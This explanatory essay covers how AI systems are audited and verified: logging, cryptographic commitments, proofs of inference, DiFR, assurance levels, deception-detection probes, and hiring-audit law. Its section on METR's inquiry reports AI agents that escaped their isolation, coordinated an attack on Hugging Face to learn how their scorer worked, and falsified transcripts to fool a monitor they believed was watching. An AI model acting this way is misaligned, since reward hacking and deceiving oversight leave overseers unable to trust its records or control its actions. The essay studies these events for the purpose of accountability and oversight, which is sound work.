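Failing an audit proves that a system has a failure mode, but passing one proves much less. In the experiments, systems with serious weaknesses often passed when the auditor used a fixed plan that was bad at finding those weaknesses. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues show that a pass is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Even then, their definition excludes groups that make up less than 5 percent of inputs. A perfect audit of this kind could therefore miss a failure on one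 request in 10,000, which would affect 120,000 of the 1.2 billion requests.

### Evidence from use

Real use avoids several of these problems. The inputs follow the operational profile by definition, the model has no test to detect, and there are many more cases. If the operators of the service with 1.2 billion requests send 1 percent of them to a new version and see no failures, they have 12 million passes. The upper limit for the full 1.2 billion then falls from 360,000 failures to 300.

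But this works only if someone notices the failures, and an urgent letter at the bottom of a pile may be found only after an eviction, if at all. Any failures also harm the people who use the new version.

The best-known example is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n bound, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into use.

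Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, about 31 million of them in the preceding three months. At that pace, it would reach the bound of 275 million miles around the end of 2026. The bound has not changed since 2016, but Waymo's fleet is now much larger, and most of its evidence comes from carrying passengers on public roads.

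Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to almost 580 million. The evidence on injuries is already much stronger, because human drivers cause them far more often than deaths. In Waymo's own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. But Waymo has updated its software repeatedly over those miles, so part of this record comes from versions no longer in use.

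## What records of a system's decisions can prove

Waymo's miles are evidence about its current software only if someone knows which version drove them. Investigating a single decision requires the same kind of record. Suppose a tenant writes to a benefits office that bailiffs are coming on Friday. A letter-sorting agent labels the letter "not urgent", and the tenant loses the flat before anyone at the office reads the letter. A reviewer who investigates a year later, when the office may have replaced the model twice, has to find out what the agent received, what it did and which model it used.

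A system is auditable if it leaves enough reliable evidence for someone else to check claims about it afterwards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Reproducibility means that the same inputs give the same output. All three properties help an auditor, but a system can have them and still not be auditable. For example, a tax office could publish the complete code of its billing program but keep no record of the bills it sent. Nobody could then check whether a bill from last March came from that program. Conversely, a lender could keep its scoring rule secret but store records that let a court check any disputed score.

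### The evidence a reviewer needs

To investigate the tenant's letter, a reviewer would need at least the following:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The input, including the instructions around the letter | Did the agent receive the whole letter? |
| The output, including every action | What did the agent do besides choosing a label? |
| The model version | Which model should the reviewer run again? |
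| The configuration, such as temperature and number format | Did the model run with the approved settings? |
| The random seed | Does the recorded label match the random draw? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the sender's file contain that day? |
| Approvals, with names and dates | Who allowed this version to handle real letters? |

Tool results are easy to lose because a sender's file may have changed since the agent read it. Kroll and colleagues therefore want systems to record everything they take from their environment as an explicit input.

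Many organisations keep much less than this. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry, and that poor logging is one obstacle for auditors.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the systems in use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and decisions about welfare benefits. The article lists specific items to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems it describes the purpose of the logs, so a log might comply without containing a random seed. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months, so the logs may have been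 deleted by the time of a review a year later.

The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

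### Procedural regularity

A log is weak evidence if the office under investigation can edit it. Publishing the rule doesn't solve this problem either, because people can still wonder whether the office applied the published rule to them. Kroll and colleagues call the property that would reassure them procedural regularity. It means that everyone goes through the same procedure and that nobody designed the procedure to disadvantage a particular person. They break it down into four requirements:

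- The same rule produces every decision.
- The office fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

An office could try to show all this by publishing everything, but then tax cheats would learn which details trigger an audit, and applicants would lose their privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose two cryptographic tools that can provide evidence without revealing the data.

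A cryptographic commitment lets the office keep a file secret now and prove later that it hasn't changed. To commit to a file m, the office picks a long random number r, called the opening key, and publishes the hash c = H(m, r). Later it can reveal m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the original, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that gives the same hash. The random number keeps short files secret. If the office hashed "urgent" or "not urgent" without it, anyone could hash both and see which matched.

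A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, Ada can't tell red from green, and Ben wants to convince her that two balls have different colours without telling her which is red. Ada hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. If the balls looked identical to him, he would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

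For a computer program, the proof covers each step of the calculation. Many proof systems encode these steps as polynomials, so that a wrong step makes two polynomials differ when they should be identical. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so checking one random point from a vastly larger set will almost certainly expose the error. Extra random numbers mixed into the calculation prevent the check from revealing the data.

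### The visa lottery

Every year the United States offers 50,000 permanent resident visas by lottery to people from countries that send it few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. It then takes a certain number from the top of each list and checks whether those people are eligible.

Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. Winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they won by secretly helping the US government. The department initially announced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors.

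Kroll and colleagues explain that the department could not easily disprove the suspicion, because its program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system and gives a different result each time it runs. An official could rerun the program until a friend won. If the friend has a 1 percent chance in each draw, this takes 100 runs on average, and a computer can do thousands in minutes. A proof that the program is fair doesn't help, because it doesn't show how many times the official ran it.

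Their redesign would work roughly like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to the lottery program and another to a secret random number of its own.
2. When applications close, it publishes commitments to all of them.
3. Independent organisations draw a second random number at a public ceremony. The program combines the two numbers into a seed.
4. The program uses the seed to put the applicants in order. A simple way to do this is to hash the seed together with each application and sort the applications by the result.
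5. The department announces the winners, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications with this seed, produces exactly these winners.
6. If anyone disputes the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments. It can then check that the program follows the law.

The department has to choose its number and finalize the applications before the ceremony. If it could choose its number afterward, it could try a million numbers and keep the one that suited it. If it could still edit applications then, it could add a space to a friend's address, see where the friend ranked, and try again.

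The same tools can prove some properties of the rule itself. A program that scores loan applications could calculate each score twice, once with the applicant's gender reversed, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the two scores always matched. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a system needs these features from the start, because nobody can add them later if the system didn't keep the necessary records.

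### Signed models

A cryptographic commitment works for a file of any size, so it can cover a learned model with billions of weights as well as the visa lottery's short program, which follows a rule set by law. The developer can publish a hash of the model's weights, and an auditor can sign a statement that it tested the model with that hash.

The signature is useful only if the same model is running. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with American voting machines. Many places require certified software, but officials have installed uncertified updates. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports considerable interest in proving which version of an AI model is running, so that auditors and users can tell whether earlier test results still apply.

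The same open model can give noticeably different results depending on which company hosts it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies hosting Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2. On a rough measure of how the model used tools, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version.

### Proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A proof of inference shows that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take more than 18 days.

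In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main results. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system from MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (about 32 billion weights) |
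| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
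| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The GPU times are not directly comparable because each team measured its system against different software for running the model. According to Solberg, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. An office could afford that for a disputed letter, though probably not for every chatbot message. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

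Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between runs, so both systems' proofs apply to a modified version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. According to Solberg, the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's version and the original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's version at every token. A provider that wants to prove its answers this way therefore has to serve the whole-number version.

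That version can be less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. But Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Buyers would also need to find out what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer, although an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Solberg adds that if someone cuts an answer short, FlashProve accepts it as a complete, shorter answer. Solberg has an interest in pointing out a competitor's weaknesses, but Ticong also reports that the main benchmark checked one token per request.

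The proof software may contain mistakes too. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The fast proof checker has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with a slower one written in Lean on every test proof. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

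A record of an agent's decisions would need to cover more than a single prompt and its answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs that also cover hidden instructions, tool calls and conversations with several turns. Such a proof could show that the letter sorter received "no known risk" from the office's database, but not that the database entry was correct.

Faster methods give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all of a model's intermediate results and then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion weights. This kind of random check is good at catching a provider that used the wrong model throughout, but it could easily miss a change to a few numbers.

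### DiFR

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", works with ordinary floating-point models. The checker needs the model's weights, the prompt, the answer, the settings and the random seed. Many programs that run language models pick each token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each candidate token's logit and choosing the candidate with the largest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so the checker can reproduce them.

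For example, a model gives "high", "medium" and "low" logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.2 and −0.3, so the checker expects "medium". DiFR's score is the gap between the largest total and the total for the token that the provider reported:

- If the provider reported "medium", the score is 0.
- If it reported "high", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain.
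- If it reported "low", the score is 2.5, which suggests a different model, seed or setting.

The checker can process a whole answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it. It then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from runs known to be correct, including runs on other types of GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. When the provider followed the rules, more than 98 percent of its tokens matched the checker's exactly. With 300 tokens, DiFR could distinguish an honest provider from one that had compressed the weights to 4 bits to save money, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A subtler form of compression, which affects only the model's stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

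The method was worse at detecting small changes when honest providers used different hardware. For the largest model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. It detected both when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider.

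A simpler test measures only how probable the provider's tokens are on average, and it needs no seed. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that a cheating provider can pass it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. DiFR still detected this cheating, because very few tokens are acceptable when the verifier knows the seed.

Another method has the provider save a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. This detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. However, a provider could write its own text, run the correct model on it and save a genuine fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

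If a company keeps its model's weights secret, its customers cannot use DiFR, but the company can use it to look for faults in its own service, such as the one that put Thai characters into Claude's answers. If the weights are public, anyone can ask a provider for answers at a temperature of zero and check them without knowing the sampling seed. However, a dishonest provider could use the correct model only for those requests.

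DiFR is also much better at judging a provider than at judging a single decision. The tenant's label is only a few tokens long, so the label's score would mean little unless the gap was large. If the office had used batch-invariant kernels, an exact rerun with the recorded seed would be better evidence.

### Whether the rule was good

A system can have perfect records and still follow a bad rule. If a lottery program broke the law by giving some applicants two entries, the department could still commit to that program, run it honestly and prove that it produced the result. Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not make a policy good.

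Records of approval have the same weakness. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts. Under a model rule that judges can adopt, people who use AI in a court filing must review it carefully, and their signature certifies that they did. Court staff may use only approved tools, but approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A court could therefore have a complete record of who approved a tool and who signed each document without knowing how often the tool gets the law wrong. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

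Careful review can't always make up for this. A lawyer can look up every case that a document cites, but can't tell from the document whether the tool left out an important one. To find out, the lawyer has to redo the research.

### Whether the record is complete

A zero-knowledge proof about the visa lottery covers the applications the department committed to. Kroll and colleagues point out that the department could add fake applications and give any visas those applications won to people of its choice. The proof would still be valid. It is hard to prove that no fake applications exist, although researchers have developed methods for a similar problem in electronic voting.

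Missing entries are easier to find if people have receipts. Suppose an office leaves 100 letters out of its log, every sender has a receipt, and each sender has a 5 percent chance of checking it against the published commitments. The chance that at least one sender notices is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. A receipt doesn't help with actions the sender never knew about, such as an agent forwarding a letter to the wrong office.

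If each record includes a hash of the one before it, changing an old record changes every later hash, so anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the tampering. Linking records this way doesn't reveal events that the system never recorded. An office could also run its sorter five times on a letter and log only the answer it preferred, unless it had committed to the random seed in advance.

An office can also refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the key. The public then knows that something is wrong, but not what. In US federal courts, if a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, a judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

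### Why the model answered as it did

With a complete record and the model's weights, a reviewer can reproduce every calculation behind the tenant's label. But there are billions of multiplications, and interpretability tools can't yet reliably extract from them a reason for the label. If the agent also wrote an explanation, the log proves that it produced those words, but not that they describe how it chose the label.

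The reviewer can still edit the recorded letter and run the model again, for example without its two polite opening paragraphs. If the label changed to "urgent", that would show that those paragraphs affected the label for this letter. To find out whether polite openings cause the model to miss other emergencies, the reviewer would have to repeat the experiment on many more letters.

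## What independent audits can establish

The tenant who lost the flat has little reason to trust the benefits office's review of itself, however complete its records are. In an audit, a party examines a system or organisation against stated claims or standards and reports its findings. People often call several other activities audits too. Suppose the office claims that its sorter finds 80 percent of urgent letters and that staff read every letter within five days.

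- An evaluation measures something. A tester runs the sorter on 1,000 letters that experts consider urgent, and it flags 74 percent of them.
- An audit compares evidence with the claims. An auditor might use the tester's result, check a sample of the office's log to see how long letters waited, and report that the office met the second claim but not the first.
- A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually for a limited period. An audit often comes first, but the public may see only the certificate.
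- An inspection by the developer may involve the same tests as an audit, but the developer chooses what to test and whether to tell anyone the result.

Researchers also disagree about what an audit covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after its release, and "assurance" for a check that also covers its development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for both. A check that includes development can find more, such as the keyword labelling behind the message tool at the Department for Work and Pensions.

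Kim and colleagues point out that internal reviewers have conflicts of interest, while outsiders may not get the information they need. Much of the debate over AI audits is about how to give outsiders enough access without making them dependent on the company they examine.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The levels indicate how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted without checking.

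| Level and duration | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited), weeks to a few months | Tests one system through an API and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company says about the system | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate), months | Repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff, reads records of decisions and checks that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
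| AAL-3 (high), several years | Has full access to all models and follows training, releases and computer use as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high), continuous | Works alongside other independent teams, makes unannounced visits, tests chips for tampering and uses logs that reveal any alteration | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion |

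Suppose a company claims that it has never trained a large model without a safety review. At AAL-1, the auditor relies almost entirely on the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor can read the review records for a few models and rule out that the company carelessly skipped those reviews. At AAL-3, the auditor can account for the company's computing power and so rule out an undisclosed large training run. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out such a run even if the company is falsifying its accounts.

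When Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, and a few recent assessments had reached it. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and called both dates uncertain. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

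A higher level makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable, but doesn't make the system safer, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Even honest records and full access can't show that a model will behave well on inputs nobody has tried. The levels draw on practice in fields such as accounting and arms control, not on measurements of how many faults each kind of audit finds. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain from demand for deeper audits.

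### Access, data and computing power

In the influential paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need a model's weights and activations, and information about how developers built it, because tests of inputs and outputs alone can miss serious problems. The experiment with a planted objective seemed to support them, but it did not separate the benefit of seeing the weights from that of seeing the training data.

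Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's resources separately. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to answer a question about another model. They varied three things:

- Access ranged from the model's answer alone, through the score behind the answer, to the activations in its hidden layers. They revealed the layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output.
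- Data was the number of queries the auditor could make, or for language models the number of recorded conversations.
- Computing power was the number of weights in the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, on three audit tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models, each with five inputs, on synthetic data and let the probe make between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

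An auditor can estimate the gap in a lender's approval rates between two groups without looking inside the lender's model, because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs. Suppose the model approves about half of all applicants. If the auditor tests it on 50 applicants from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to 1 point.

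The second task was to catch a developer who cheats, and success depended decisively on the auditor's access. The auditor asks for the model's answer about one applicant, and the developer sends back the model's answer about another. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,500 small synthetic models, always substituting a similar applicant for whom the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A probe given only the answers did no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an answer such as "rejected" is believable for either applicant.

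Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. The average AUC with full access was still only about 0.7. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped. The developer in this experiment sent real activations from the wrong applicant. A developer who invented the activations might be harder to catch, though faking a consistent set would take more work than faking an answer.

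The third task was to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and recorded conversations in which the model was instructed to be truthful or to deceive the user. A probe given 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 on 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

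The probes did much worse when the models lied for other reasons. In one case, a model claimed not to know the answer to a question from a user who had said they wanted to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 for new kinds. For one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra data often made performance on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to the old kind. An auditor with deep access who gets an excellent score on known kinds of lies could therefore overestimate how well the probe detects others.

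Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the question the auditor has to answer. That seems right, but a regulator can't use their figures to decide how much of each to require. The models in the first two tasks had a few hundred to a thousand or so weights and learned from artificial data. The language models were realistic, but people had told them to lie. Training the probe also requires having the right answers in advance, and a real auditor usually doesn't have them. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

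### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results.

OpenAI had been testing the agents on a set of hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts.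 As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all of them small experiments.

The investigators worked under tight conditions:

- Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.
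- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It also allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

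METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report mentions it. OpenAI also provided more than first agreed. Only one visit was originally planned. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. When the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen.

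The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor with two records of the same events can use one to find gaps in the other. Here, a missing transcript would leave messages on the board with no known author, but the check would not reveal an agent missing from both records.

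Apart from OpenAI's terms, the investigation was limited by its reliance on AI agents to read the transcripts, which was necessary because many were millions of tokens long. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR found no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied in their analysis, but could not rule it out.

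METR's inquiry provides strong evidence about how the agents cooperated, but very little about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full account of what happened before and after the attack is in OpenAI's report. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

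### New York City's hiring audits

OpenAI invited its investigators, but New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The ratio is similar to the fairness gap in Goyal and colleagues' first task, so an auditor can calculate it from the tool's decisions without seeing inside the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a very low ratio can still meet the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination apply.

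In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates under New York City's Local Law 144. The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

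The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one that had not complied. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the right department. The measurement the law requires is fairly easy, and the law's main weakness is that nobody reliably checks which companies have to make it.

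### New legal duties

Illinois has passed a broader law. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The revenue threshold makes it much easier to tell which developers must commission an audit than it is in New York. Because a compliance audit checks whether a company followed the rules, it can't be more demanding than the rules themselves.

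California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not count as one, because the law's narrow definition concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They also list a California law on companion chatbots, signed in September 2026, among recent laws that require audits or similar assessments.

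Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its powers under Article 92 of the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or to source code. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, and must give these assessors suitable access, which can include activations and versions with the fewest safety measures. A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a great deal because qualified evaluators are scarce.

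### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would offer similar access. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

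Anthropic's first partner is the consulting company Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic saying that the evaluators' access will be "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. This access could reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss, such as a safety team under pressure to approve a release, and could bring an auditor closer to AAL-3 than any short visit could. But Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* notes that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators examine, what they can see or how they report concerns.

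Rules on reporting matter because evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the two may be less frank with future evaluators.

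A company that gives access voluntarily can also withhold it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in the same month Amodei made his promise.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must never depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, because the client still decides who gets the next contract. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also warn against depending heavily on one client. Other fields often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees, which would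 be hard to meet with so few frontier companies. For AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

The Accenture agreement doesn't meet that last condition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it stands to gain if they trust the technology. On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

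METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face inquiry, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. The investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say in the report that this affected how they drafted and edited it, but they stand by their conclusions.

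Because that pressure comes from the company's power to refuse access, a legal right of access would remove it, but different funding wouldn't. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body that audits the auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. This body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

### Who chooses the scope

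An audit can mislead even when it is accurate about everything it examined. Suppose the benefits office has one sorter for letters in English and a much worse one for letters in other languages. If it invites an auditor to test only the first, the report will be favourable and true. Brundage and colleagues call this problem portfolio blindness. It can arise at AI companies because they run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. A related error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. An auditor might also examine the security of a company's public service but overlook the computers that store its model weights.

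One proposal is to treat the whole company as the subject of the audit, even when the auditor can examine only part of it. The auditor should choose the methods, be able to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, and list everything the audit left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding, as financial auditors may do.

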